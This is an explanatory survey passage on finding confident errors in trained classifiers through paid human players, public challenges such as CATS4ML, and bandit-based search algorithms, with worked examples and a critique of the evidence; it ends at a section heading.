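# Human-guided search for high-confidence errors of trained classifiers

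## What is a high-confidence error, and why are people needed to find it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs or web pages into hateful and harmless. Its developers train it on correctly labeled examples. It then gives each new input a label and a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should express how likely the label is to be right. A high-confidence error is a wrong label whose score is above a chosen threshold. The classifier's output doesn't distinguish these errors from correct, confident predictions, and since about 2011 researchers have developed ways to use human effort to find them. Most of the early experiments used classifiers that are small by 2026 standards.

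*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual illustration, an imaginary cat-and-dog classifier trained on photos that contain only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in these photos, so the classifier may learn to use only colour and ignore other useful features, such as whiskers and nose shape. A classifier that does this will label a white dog "cat" with a high score. It will make the same error on other white dogs, which therefore form a blind spot, a group of similar inputs on which the classifier is often wrong with high confidence.

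The score can stay high even for an animal so unlike the training dogs, because the score is relative. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that the usual classifier divides a total of 1 among its labels, so a score near 1 means only that one label fit much better than the others, and that label may still fit badly. In an extreme case from *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* (Han, Dong and Demartini, 2021), a classifier trained on zebras, birds and trains labelled an airplane "bird" with a score of 0.999. A better image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) does not fix this. When Chen and colleagues replaced an older encoder with a stronger one, the share of familiar aircraft types that the system accepted and named correctly rose from 10% to about 50%. But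 among unfamiliar aircraft with scores of at least 0.9, the share that it accepted as familiar also rose, from 48% to 87%.

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, name the usual causes of high-confidence errors. The training data may lack a subgroup, as with the white dogs. The inputs may change between training and use, as when a firm trains a classifier on electronics reviews and runs it on book reviews. Or the classifier may be too simple for its task. For example, a classifier that only counts words must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score.

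Lakkaraju and colleagues treat the classifier as a black box that returns a label and a score, and assume no access to its training data. Whoever runs the search picks the threshold and a critical class, the predicted label for which an error does the most harm. The search covers every input that received that label with a score above the threshold. An oracle, a person or panel whose answers count as the truth, can label a limited number of these inputs, called the query budget. With "cat" as the critical class, a threshold of 0.9 and a budget of 100, the task is to choose 100 of the photos confidently labeled "cat" for a person to check, so that the person finds the dogs mislabeled as cats.

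A grey dog that the classifier labels "cat" at 0.55 is an error too, but a low-confidence one, and its low score is a reason to doubt the label. The literature often calls low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". Researchers choose the threshold between the two. Early papers typically set it at 0.65 for tasks with two classes, according to *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018). That is low, since the winning label in such tasks always scores at least 0.5. Recent work often uses 0.9, so counts of "unknown unknowns" from different papers are not directly comparable.

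### Why reviewing the uncertain cases misses them

Active learning is a long-established machine learning method for choosing which inputs a person should label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes its simplest form, uncertainty sampling, in which the program picks the inputs it classifies with the least confidence. In one of the survey's examples, a classifier that sorts posts about baseball from posts about hockey reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, compared with 73% after 30 chosen at random.

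For finding high-confidence errors, the same method is close to the worst possible. It ranks inputs by how unsure the classifier is, so the white dog, labelled "cat" with 0.97 confidence, comes near the end, after every greyish animal in the collection. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) write in *Beat the Machine* that such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". They make the same criticism of query-by-committee, which trains several classifiers and asks a person about the inputs on which they disagree. If all the classifiers learned from the same black dogs, they may well agree that the white one is a cat.

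Any rule that calls for human help only at low confidence leaves high-confidence errors unreviewed. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommend that a diagnostic system hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. This is sensible, but a doctor would still not review a confident misdiagnosis. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, illustrate the usual practice with a photo that may or may not show a cat, which a person is asked to verify only when the system's confidence is low.

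How many errors a review of low-confidence predictions misses depends on the classifier. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) reports on one that sorts plant photos into 120 categories of health and disease. It is right on 98.46% of 16,363 test images, which leaves 252 errors. The paper's accuracy figures at several cut-offs imply that reviewing the least confident 5% of predictions, about 850 images, would catch roughly 201 of the errors. Extending the review to the least confident 20% would add nearly 2,500 images and catch about nine more errors, or one in some 270 images. Some 42 errors would remain among the unreviewed images, a rate of about one in 310. So after the first few percent, the confidence score barely helps the reviewer find more errors.

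Other automatic signals help a little. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026), the confidence score of a classifier for eight medical findings ranked a wrong prediction as more doubtful than a correct one 74% of the time. Adding a second signal, how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off, raised this to 77%.

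A stronger model could check the classifier's decisions, but strong models make confident errors too. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol decide, for 9,852 items, whether a text contained a particular type of fault, such as a false claim or a self-contradiction. Averaged over five types of fault, the model gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. A person who reviewed only the other 12% of decisions would miss more than two thirds of the errors. Unlike an ordinary classifier's scores, these are estimates that gpt-6-sol writes down on request. But gpt-6-luna, which returns label probabilities directly, also made 47% of its errors at 0.9 or above. For the three smaller providers' models and Perplexity's, the share was between 10% and 30%.

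The correction therefore has to come from a source whose knowledge does not depend on the classifier's training data, such as a person who already knows what dogs are and can recognize the white one.

### What checking at random costs

If the score cannot direct the reviewer, the fallback is to have people label randomly drawn inputs. Attenberg and colleagues calculate what this would cost a firm that wants to keep advertisements off hateful web pages. The severe error is labeling a hateful page benign, so "benign" is the critical class. A cardholder will complain about a fraudulent charge, but nobody tells the firm about a hateful page that passes as benign, so the page may stay up with an advertisement beside it.

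Assume that 0.1% of pages are hateful and that the classifier is right on 95% of each class. (The paper prints "95% error rate", but the arithmetic only works if it means accuracy.) A random draw of 20,000 pages then looks like this:

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful pages | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Benign pages | 999 | 18,981 | 19,980 |

The reviewers read 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the classifier missed, and about 1,000 of those pages are false alarms. If they skip every page labelled hateful, they avoid the false alarms but still have 18,982 pages labelled benign to search for the one miss. That miss may not be a high-confidence error, and finding one with a score above 0.9 could take several times as long.

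The assumptions also understate the work needed to find a miss. Attenberg and colleagues put the true share of hateful pages far below 0.1%, and at 0.01% the same calculation gives 200,000 pages per miss. They add that a reliable label often takes more than one reader. Errors this rare still matter, because a filter that processes a billion pages at the assumed rates lets 50,000 hateful ones through. To find such errors, Attenberg and colleagues paid people for bringing in pages that fooled the classifier.

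### Calibration does not remove them

A natural response is to fix the scores. A classifier is calibrated if its scores agree with the share of its predictions that are correct: of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Guo and colleagues write the condition as

P(predicted label = true label | score = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Overconfidence is the amount by which a classifier's confidence score exceeds the share of its predictions that are correct. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-luna was right on 77% of the decisions it scored at 0.9 or higher, so it was overconfident on those decisions by at least 13 percentage points.

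A classifier with no overconfidence would still make high-confidence errors. By definition, a calibrated classifier is wrong on 5% of the predictions it scores at 0.95, and Maurer and Bennette object to early searches partly because these expected errors were counted as discoveries. The plant classifier is close to calibrated, with an average gap of 1.58 percentage points between its scores and its accuracy, yet 82 of its 252 errors had scores above 0.95 and 18 had scores above 0.99.

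Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a blind spot. Suppose the pet classifier scores 1,000 photos at 0.95 and gets exactly 50 of the labels wrong, so it is well calibrated at that score. If those 50 photos show the only white dogs in the set, its accuracy on white dogs is zero, but no one could tell from the calibration figure.

Temperature scaling, the standard repair and the one Guo and colleagues recommend, does not solve this problem. It adjusts all of a classifier's scores with a single parameter, which developers fit on labelled examples held back from training. That parameter can lower every score, but it cannot single out the white dogs. If the held-back photos come from the same source as the training photos, they also contain no white dogs to learn from. Calibrating first does make a search easier to interpret. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence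 Errors* (2020) applies temperature scaling to every classifier before the search starts, so that the errors found are less likely to reflect scores that were too high overall.

### Where a search looks, and what it is for

A pool-based search picks the inputs to check from a fixed collection of unlabelled ones, while an open-ended search lets people bring, write or alter inputs themselves. Han and colleagues divide earlier work in much the same way, into algorithms that select from existing data and crowdsourcing that adds to it.

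No algorithm can find a white dog in a pool that contains none, however large the budget. The pool's advantage is that its inputs are real, and their proportions are realistic if the pool resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use. An open-ended search can reach inputs the pool lacks. For example, a person who suspects that the classifier relies on colour can photograph a white dog. Han and colleagues object that this approach suits text better than images, which workers can rarely make to order and find only slowly on the web. People do at least produce inputs that other people can label. In a 1992 experiment that Settles recounts, by contrast, a program composed its own queries for a handwriting task, and many of the images contained no recognisable character.

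Some projects combine pool-based search with human choice. In the challenge that Aroyo and Paritosh announced, every image came from an existing public collection, but participants, rather than a prescribed algorithm, chose among them. Participants earned points when human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

The right kind of search depends on its purpose. If the aim is to show that a failure exists, a single misclassified white dog is enough, however it was found. A hospital or court that bought its classifier from outside may need only one such example to stop trusting it in some class of cases.

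Estimating how often the failure occurs is much harder. If a tester collects 40 photos of white dogs and the classifier gets all 40 wrong, the tester has learned a good deal about how it handles white dogs, but not how many of next month's photos will show one. Estimating that requires a random sample, or knowing how likely each input was to be included, which brings back the burden of the 20,000 pages. Attenberg and colleagues list hedging risks among the reasons to study a model's errors, and hedging a risk seems to require some idea of its size.

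The remaining aim is to supply data for repairing the classifier. For this, the developer wants many errors with correct labels. The errors should also be varied, because 40 photos of the same white dog may teach the classifier about only one animal. It is less clear that a search for high-confidence errors is the best way to get such data. Bansal and Weld designed their search to help users understand the limits of a classifier built by someone else. They suggest that active learning is probably better for someone who mainly wants to improve performance.

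## What happens when people are paid to beat a classifier?

In "Beat the Machine", players earn money for finding web pages that the current classifier gets wrong. Ipeirotis, Attenberg and Provost designed it after an earlier way of paying people had failed. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes advertisers who needed a new web page classifier within days, such as a drug company that had to keep its advertisements off pages about swine flu. To get training data fast, his team paid people online to search for example pages. After a while, the new pages resembled the ones the team already had. The classifier did very well in tests on such pages but failed with high confidence on kinds of page that nobody had sent in.

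### Four versions of the game

In the first version, players submitted web addresses. They earned 1 cent for every five addresses, plus up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had mislabelled. Attenberg and colleagues recruited the players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that closed in 2026. Human judges served as the oracle, and a player won the bonus if the judges' label for a page differed from the classifier's. To make collusion harder, the researchers recruited the judges elsewhere, using trained workers from another site, oDesk, for the live system and student interns for the experiments. Judging took from a few minutes to a few hours, and players could not tell whether they were playing well until it was done.

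The second version ran the classifier on each address immediately and showed the player the result. A player who disagreed with the label could submit the page for provisional points, which became cash once the judges confirmed the error. This fixed the delay, but players now looked for the easy errors. Because nearly all web pages are harmless, a harmless page flagged as hateful is much easier to find than a hateful page passed as harmless, and the game paid the same for both. Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and always insisting that the classifier was wrong.

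The third version split the game into two tasks. Players looked only for offensive pages that the classifier labelled benign in the first task, and only for harmless pages that it labelled offensive in the second. In the first task, the system could now reject any page that the classifier clearly labelled hateful, without sending it to a judge. Players had been submitting such pages as "not hateful" in the hope that a judge would agree.

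The fourth version made the bonus grow with the size of the classifier's error. Suppose the classifier gives each page a hate score between 0 and 1. A hateful page should score 1, so its error is 1 minus its score. A hateful page labelled benign with 100% confidence, which means a score of 0, earned the full 50 cents. One labelled benign with 75% confidence earned less. A player could also earn a little for a correct but doubtful label, such as a hateful page with a score of 0.6. On a strictly proportional scale, these three pages would earn 50, 37.5 and 20 cents.

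Attenberg and colleagues give no error rates for the first three versions, so it is unclear how much each change helped.

### Players compared with random checks

Attenberg and colleagues ran the final version of the game against two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with a standard quality check, a random sample stratified by score, in which they divided the range of scores into bands of equal width, drew the same number of pages at random from each band and had people label them. A stratified sample usually contains more errors than a plain random one because it includes more of the pages that the classifier scores with low confidence.

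The players still did better. For hate speech, 27% of their submissions were errors, compared with 9% of the random checks. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The errors the players found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had labelled an offensive page benign with 100% confidence. Most of the errors from the random checks had scores close to the point where the label changes.

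These percentages measure different things, however. The people doing the random checks labelled whatever page came up, while the players saw the classifier's label first and chose whether to submit. Suppose a player tries 40 pages, drops 36 that the classifier plainly got right and submits the other four, and the judges confirm one as an error. The player has found errors in 25% of the pages submitted but 2.5% of the pages tried. Attenberg and colleagues report only the rate per submission, and they give no figure for errors found per hour. They also don't separate the two tasks, so the 27% may include many harmless pages flagged as hateful, which players found easy to collect.

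The table also compares the cost of each error. According to Ipeirotis, a student intern paid $15 an hour labels 200 sites in that time, which comes to 7.5 cents a page. The table applies that price to every page that someone had to judge. For the game, it adds the base payment and assumes that every error earned the full 50 cents. It leaves out the small bonuses for correct but doubtful labels.

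| | Errors per 100 random checks | Errors per 100 submissions | Cost per error, random checks | Cost per error, game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9 | 27 | 83 cents | up to 79 cents |
| Adult content | 16 | just over 25 | 47 cents | up to 81 cents |

The game's advantage was in finding severe errors, though it was not clearly a cheaper way to find errors in general. If the classifier was fully confident in one error out of four, each of those errors cost about $3 at most to find. By contrast, checking 20,000 random pages to find one missed hateful page, as in the earlier calculation, would cost $1,500 at the interns' rate, and nearly $100 even at the Mechanical Turk rate that Ipeirotis quotes, about half a cent a page.

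Part of the saving came from paying players mainly when they succeeded, not for the time they spent searching. At a 27% success rate, a player who spent five minutes on each submission would earn at most about $1.60 an hour from the base payment and error bonuses.

Players earned the largest bonus for errors the classifier made at full confidence, so a large share of such errors was to be expected. The result shows that untrained people could find these errors when paid to look, but it doesn't show how common the errors were on the web.

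### Do the errors form patterns?

Attenberg and colleagues tested whether the players had found isolated oddities or whole groups of pages that the classifier handled badly. They trained a new model on the players' finds alone to separate the offensive pages that the original classifier had passed from the harmless pages that it had flagged. They used cross-validation, which means training on part of the collection, testing on the rest and repeating with different parts. If the errors were unrelated oddities, training on some of them would not help the model classify the others.

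The new model did well, and better than a second model trained and tested in the same way on pages from the random checks. Each model did badly on the other's pages. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the players had found systematic failures in areas the random checks had not reached.

This is reasonable evidence of blind spots, but the players' habits may have made the patterns look stronger. Ipeirotis says that once people found a blind spot in the classifier, they kept using it, and his example is pornography in several languages. If one player submits 30 similar pages, cross-validation will put some in the training set and others in the test set, and the model will score well on them. The blind spot is real, but the test is little help in estimating how many others there are or how much of the web this one covers.

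Another possible explanation is that the new model learned the old classifier's rule in reverse. This could work because every page in the collection is an error, so its true label is the opposite of the one the original classifier gave. The reversed rule would be easiest to learn where the old scores were extreme, as many were among the players' finds. The poor results across the two collections suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because a reversed rule should also have worked on the errors from the random checks.

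Ipeirotis proposed a new scale of rewards to stop players from repeatedly exploiting the same weakness. A confident error that the team could not have predicted would earn the most, a confident error of a familiar kind less, and a page on which the classifier already had low confidence the least. Telling new errors from familiar ones requires a model of the errors found so far, and the pattern test suggested that such a model was feasible. He also planned to use each error as a search query, to see how many similar pages the web contained, and to pay more for the common kinds. The searches would have begun to supply the missing information about frequency. At that stage, adding the errors to the existing classifier's training data made its performance worse.

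Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost published a journal version of the work in 2015. In an interview about it with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis described a new use, in a system for detecting misconduct in financial institutions. The training data contained past cases of misconduct, and his team asked independent financial analysts to think of kinds that nobody had caught yet. He argued that a machine learning system works in a "closed world", limited to its data, while people can think of what the data lacks. In the original game, people looked for existing web pages that fooled a classifier, and a judge could read each page. An invented fraud can show that the system would miss such a case, but not that anyone has committed it.

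### CATS4ML, a challenge with photographs

In 2021 Google applied a similar idea to images in a public challenge called CATS4ML ("Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning"). Aroyo and Paritosh wanted ordinary photographs that people can label reliably but many models get confidently wrong. They contrasted these with images that a program has altered to fool a classifier, which reveal more about deliberate attacks than about everyday failures.

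The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection of about nine million pictures. A machine had labeled them, and people had checked only a small portion of the labels. *CATS4ML* (Aroyo, Paritosh and colleagues, 2021), a set of slides for entrants, explains the task. Entrants could download 1.3 million of the images and a list of 24 target labels, including "muffin", "lipstick" and "Thanksgiving". They might search the collection's website for "muffin", look through the results for things that were not muffins, and upload a list of image-label pairs.

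Entrants earned a point for each label on which human raters disagreed with the machine, so a picture of a bagel could earn two points if the machine had labelled it "doughnut" and not "bagel". Entrants competed on a leaderboard and could keep submitting until the end of April. Unlike players of Beat the Machine, they did not receive a fee for each error.

*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Only ten people entered, but they submitted more than 14,000 pairs. Removing invalid and duplicate entries left 10,668 pairs across 23 labels (one fewer than the launch material lists). Parrish and colleagues collected 19 ratings for each pair from people in the United States, India and Canada. They then collected 14 more ratings from different people for each of the 8,326 pairs on which the raters were divided or at least one model disagreed with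 the majority. A label counted as clearly right or clearly wrong if at least 66% of the ratings agreed.

For 4,104 pairs, or 38.5%, the ratings fell short of that mark. Parrish and colleagues left these pairs out when they counted the models' errors, since there was no agreed answer to compare the models with. They ran six image classifiers, built between 2015 and 2022, on the remaining 6,564 pairs:

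| Classifiers that got the pair wrong | Pairs | Share of clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,784 | 27% |
| One to five | 4,070 | 62% |
| All six | 710 | 11% |

About 45% of the unique entries were clear errors for at least one of the six classifiers. That is well above the 27% for hate speech in Beat the Machine, but each entry here was tested against six classifiers instead of one.

Raters also chose reasons for the errors from a list, and could give more than one. Among the 710 pairs that fooled every classifier, the most common reason was that the object looked like something else, as a bat looks like a bird. At least a quarter of the raters gave this reason for 55% of those pairs, compared with 33% for unusual depictions and 30% for misleading backgrounds. Across all 4,671 model errors that raters examined, unusual depictions were the most common reason, at 38%, compared with 23% for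 lookalikes. Lookalikes were therefore more likely than unusual depictions to fool every classifier.

How often an error appears in the collection depends heavily on where the entrants looked. They could choose their own labels, and 26% of the pairs were for "bird", while only 45 pairs were for "nurse". Parrish and colleagues suggest that the number of bird pictures and the ease of browsing them contributed. The entrants also looked for different things under different labels. Of the 539 "muffin" pairs, 428 clearly showed something else and 19 clearly showed a muffin, while 1,305 of the "bird" pairs clearly showed a bird and 43 clearly did not. Like the players who collected harmless pages flagged as hateful, the entrants may have gone where errors were easiest to find.

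It is also unclear how many of these errors were high-confidence. Aroyo and Paritosh set out to find confident mistakes, but Parrish and colleagues count how many classifiers were wrong, not how high their scores were. An error that all six classifiers share is probably not a fluke of one training run. But the six were variants of the same basic design, so they may well share weaknesses that other classifiers lack.

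Beat the Machine looked for the faults of particular classifiers, whereas CATS4ML also produced a test that other developers can reuse. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* (Paritosh, 2021) calls it a "black-swan benchmark", a test made of rare and unexpected cases. A new classifier's score on this test shows how well it avoids the faults people found in older classifiers, but people would have to search again to find the new classifier's own faults.

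### Later contests

Paying by severity is still in use. Kota Raju (2025) presents a game, also called Beat the Machine, that gives larger rewards for more severe errors, with an emphasis on high-confidence ones.

*When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) reports that people in data-collection projects are turning to large language models to speed up their tasks. This may not matter much if players in such a game do it, since a page that fools the classifier reveals an error however it was found. But if a judge pastes the page into a chatbot and copies the answer, the human oracle has been replaced with another model, which can make confident errors of its own.

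Careless judging was a problem long before chatbots. Ipeirotis describes a worker who labelled 99% of pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience. Such a worker can look more accurate than an honest one. If 85% of sites are harmless, someone who calls every site harmless is wrong only 15% of the time, while an honest worker who misjudges one in five sites of each kind is wrong 20% of the time. To address this, Ipeirotis had several people label the same sites and estimated each worker's error rate separately for each class. This method catches a worker who always gives the same answer. It would be less useful if several judges copied from the same language model, because they would agree even when the model was wrong.

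In both Beat the Machine and CATS4ML, nobody knew how many kinds of error there were to find. Another kind of contest addresses this by planting the errors in advance. In one described on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, the organisers secretly gave an image classifier four faults, each of which made it give a particular wrong label when a certain ordinary feature appeared in the picture. Entrants could use any method to identify the four features. Of the five successful entries, two identified all four and at least one other identified three.

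Since the organisers knew the total, they could tell exactly what each entrant had missed. The result is weaker evidence about people searching unaided, because the entrants used specialised software, including a program that generates images to fool the classifier. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because each has a single trigger that the organisers chose, while a natural blind spot can depend on several features at once. No one has a list of natural blind spots to check the answers against.

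## How can a bandit algorithm decide which inputs to check?

Players in Beat the Machine had to work out where the classifier was weak. An algorithm can do this instead, so that people only label the inputs it picks. Lakkaraju and colleagues published what they believed to be the first such algorithm in February 2017. Its pool-based search first sorts the pool into groups of similar inputs, then uses the oracle's answers to decide which group to draw from next.

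The pool consists of the N inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to the critical class, and the query budget is B. Each query has a utility:

utility = (1 if the classifier's label is wrong, 0 if it is right) − γ × cost

The cost is the effort of labelling the input, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight on that cost. Lakkaraju and colleagues set γ to 0.2. In their experiment with photos of cats and dogs, every label has a cost of 1, so the reward for a query is 0.8 if it uncovers an error and −0.2 if it doesn't. For text, the cost rises from 0 for the shortest passage to 1 for the longest.

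The goal is to maximise total utility over B queries, which means finding as many errors as possible when all labels take the same effort. Each error adds the same utility even if it closely resembles earlier ones, and Bansal and Weld object that the search therefore returns near-duplicates. With text, the algorithm learns how much effort a passage takes only after the oracle has read it. It can learn to favour groups of short passages, but it can't pick out the short ones within a group.

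### Sorting the pool

Lakkaraju and colleagues call their sorting method descriptive space partitioning. It starts with a long list of candidate patterns, generated by a standard program for finding frequent combinations of conditions. Each pattern is one or more conditions on an input's features, joined by "and", such as "contains *plot* and does not contain *dull*". A pattern covers the inputs that satisfy it. For photos, the features record which small patches of colour and texture are present.

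The method gives each pattern q a weight that combines five terms:

g(q) = λ1·g1 − λ2·g2 + λ3·g3 − λ4·g4 + λ5·g5

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| g1 | Distance of the pattern's inputs from their own average, in features |
| g2 | Distance of those inputs from the averages of the other patterns, in features |
| g3 | The same as g1, in confidence scores |
| g4 | The same as g2, in confidence scores |
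| g5 | Number of conditions in the pattern |

The λs set how much each term counts. A pattern gets a low weight if its inputs resemble one another, differ from the rest of the pool and fit a short description. Scores matter as well as features because the classifier probably used similar logic on two inputs that are alike in both. If it misclassified one, it may well have misclassified the other.

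The algorithm now has to choose a set of patterns that covers every input at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the pattern covering the most still-uncovered inputs per unit of weight, until every input is covered. An input that fits several chosen patterns goes to the one whose average is closest, so the resulting partitions don't overlap.

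A known theorem guarantees that the greedy solution weighs at most about ln N times as much as the best one. This bound is loose, since ln N is 6.9 for a pool of 1,000 inputs. The theorem also requires positive weights, and the two subtracted terms can make a weight negative if their λs are large. More importantly, the guarantee covers only the weight, and a partitioning with the lowest possible weight could still spread the errors evenly across its parts.

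Each partition comes with a readable description, so if the oracle finds many errors in one partition, the developer can stop using the classifier on inputs that fit that description.

### Partitions as slot machines

Because nobody knows in advance which partitions contain errors, deciding where to draw the next input is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, describe a player who faces several arms with unknown average payoffs and can pull one per round. A player who always pulls the arm that looks best so far may miss a better one, but trying all of them repeatedly uses many pulls on poor arms. Strategies are usually judged by their regret, the difference between what the best arm would have paid on average and what the strategy earns.

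A popular strategy, UCB-1, pulls every arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. This is the arm's average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In the form that Lakkaraju and colleagues build on, the value of partition i is

value of i = average utility in i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

where n is the number of queries so far and n_i is the number spent on partition i. After 100 queries, the bonus is 1.52 for a partition with 4 queries and 0.43 for one with 50. A partition that the search has neglected will therefore get another look sooner or later, even if its first few inputs were all correct.

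UCB-1 assumes that an arm's average payoff never changes, but in this search it does, because an input leaves the pool once the oracle has labelled it. For example, a partition of 40 inputs with 12 errors has an error rate of 30%. If the next query finds an error, 11 errors remain among 39 inputs, and the rate falls to 28.2%. If it finds a correctly classified input, 12 errors remain among 39, and the rate rises to 30.8%.

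Garivier and Moulines analyse a variant for changing payoffs, discounted UCB, which multiplies the influence of every past answer by a fixed factor in each round. With a factor of 0.5, an answer from ten rounds ago counts about a thousandth as much as a new one, even if the search hasn't touched that partition since. Lakkaraju and colleagues wanted answers to lose influence only when the partition itself changes. Their version, the "bandit for unknown unknowns" or UUB, gives an answer from step j this weight at a later step t:

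weight = inputs left in the partition at step t / inputs left in it at step j

Suppose the search has made 5 queries in the partition of 40 by step j and 10 by step t. The weight is 30/35, or about 0.86. With the same query counts in a partition of 200, it would be 190/195, or about 0.97. If the search made no queries in the partition between the two steps, the weight would be 1. (One sentence in the paper inverts the ratio, but the printed formula is the version that reduces the weight of old answers.) The user does not have to choose a discount factor. The weights apply to both the average utility and the bonus, where n_i becomes the sum of the weights in partition i and n the sum over all partitions.

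The stated reason for the discount is weaker than it looks, because the draws are random and an old answer is therefore as good a guide to the remaining inputs as a new one. In the example, the error rate has a 30% chance of falling to 28.2% and a 70% chance of rising to 30.8%, so on average it stays at exactly 30%. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2018) treats a related problem, in which an arm's payoff can only fall as the player uses it. It gives a strategy whose worst-case regret is close to the best achievable with fixed payoffs. The proof doesn't carry over directly, since a partition's error rate can also rise. Lakkaraju and colleagues support their own discount with experiments.

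### A short search

Why the discount may help all the same becomes clearer in a small example. Partition A is the one with 40 inputs and 12 errors. Partition B has 200 inputs and only 4 errors. With the payoffs from the photo experiment, the average query earns 0.10 in A and −0.18 in B, though the algorithm doesn't know this. One possible start looks like this:

| Query | Partition | Oracle finds | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards |
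|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Correct label | | |
| 2 | B | Correct label | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | A | Error | 1.36 | 1.28 |
| 4 | A | Correct label | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| 5 | B | Correct label | 1.18 | 1.06 |

After one query each, the partitions are tied, and the third query happens to go to A. It finds an error, which raises A's average, so A gets the fourth query too. That query finds no error, and B's bonus has grown in the meantime, so the fifth query goes to B. B again yields no error, and the sixth query goes to A.

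Suppose that every answer gave exactly the average reward for its partition. With a budget of 48 queries, or 20% of the 240 inputs, UUB would check all 40 inputs in A and eight in B, and would find all 12 errors in A. The same rule without the discount would check 34 inputs in A and 14 in B and find about ten errors, while 48 random checks would find about three.

The discount causes this difference by changing the bonus. As A empties, its old answers lose weight, so the sum of weights in A peaks at about 15 and then falls, although the number of queries keeps rising. The smaller sum increases the bonus, which keeps the search in A until A is empty. Real answers are noisier than averages, so an actual search would sometimes do worse.

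One drawback is that the bonus stays high in small partitions. In a partition of only 10 inputs, the sum of weights never exceeds 4, so the search will tend to check all 10 even if the classifier labeled every one correctly. If the pool is split into many tiny partitions, these checks could use up much of the budget.

### What the experiments found

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

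| Dataset | Critical class | Why the classifier makes confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences from film reviews | Positive | Training data lacks some subgroups of negative sentences |
| 10,000 sentences about films | Objective | Training data lacks some subgroups of subjective sentences |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 photos of cats and dogs | Cat | Training only on black dogs and on cats of other colours |

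The experiments used a threshold of 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the pool, and the results for UUB are averages over 100 runs. The main results are for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. Further tests used other classifiers, including a neural network with five hidden layers, which is very small by 2026 standards.

They first checked whether the partitions gathered the errors together. They measured this by entropy, which is 0 if all the errors fall in one partition and rises as they spread out. The entropy was 32–37% lower than for random groups of the same sizes, so the method concentrated the errors but still left them in several partitions. For comparison, errors spread evenly over eight partitions have an entropy of 3, and a fall of one third would reduce it to 2, the value for four partitions. The method also gave lower entropy than k-means,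 a standard clustering method, on all four datasets.

Next they gave the same partitions to UUB and to several other bandit strategies. UUB had the lowest regret on the photos and on both sets of sentences. On the Amazon reviews, discounted UCB with a factor of 0.5 did slightly better. But its performance depended on the factor, and there is no easy way to tell which factor is best when the pool is unlabelled.

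The complete method, which combines the partitions with the bandit, also had lower regret than four simpler ways of choosing inputs. One chose inputs at random, and another chose those with the least confident predictions. The other two had access to the training data, which UUB did not, and chose the inputs that least resembled it. Since every photo costs the same to label, lower regret on the photos means more errors found.

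The search also worked as intended on the photos. One partition consisted of white chihuahuas, another of brown dogs and a third of white cats. The search soon drew all the chihuahuas and kept returning to the brown dogs. It drew fewer of the white cats, which the classifier had been trained on and mostly got right.

Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. They measured the ratio of errors found to errors predicted by the confidence scores. Maurer and Bennette ran each search 1,000 times, with 100 queries from a pool of 1,000. On cat and dog photos, the bandit's typical ratio was no better than that from checking the least confident inputs. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* reports another 1,000 runs, with 50 queries from pools of 2,000 and with calibrated classifiers. The bandit found about as many errors as the scores predicted on two of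 three image collections. On the third, a set of portraits, both the bandit and random checking found nearly twice as many as predicted.

These results count against the bandit search, though perhaps not against the full method. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not release their code or data, so the later tests used a reconstruction by Bansal and Weld. That version groups the inputs with k-means instead of descriptive space partitioning, and it compares photos by their raw pixels. Two pictures of white dogs can differ in most of their pixels if one dog is on grass and the other on a sofa. The later tests also allowed only 50 queries, or 2.5% of the pool, compared with 20% in the original experiments.

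### Do errors cluster, and can the features show it?

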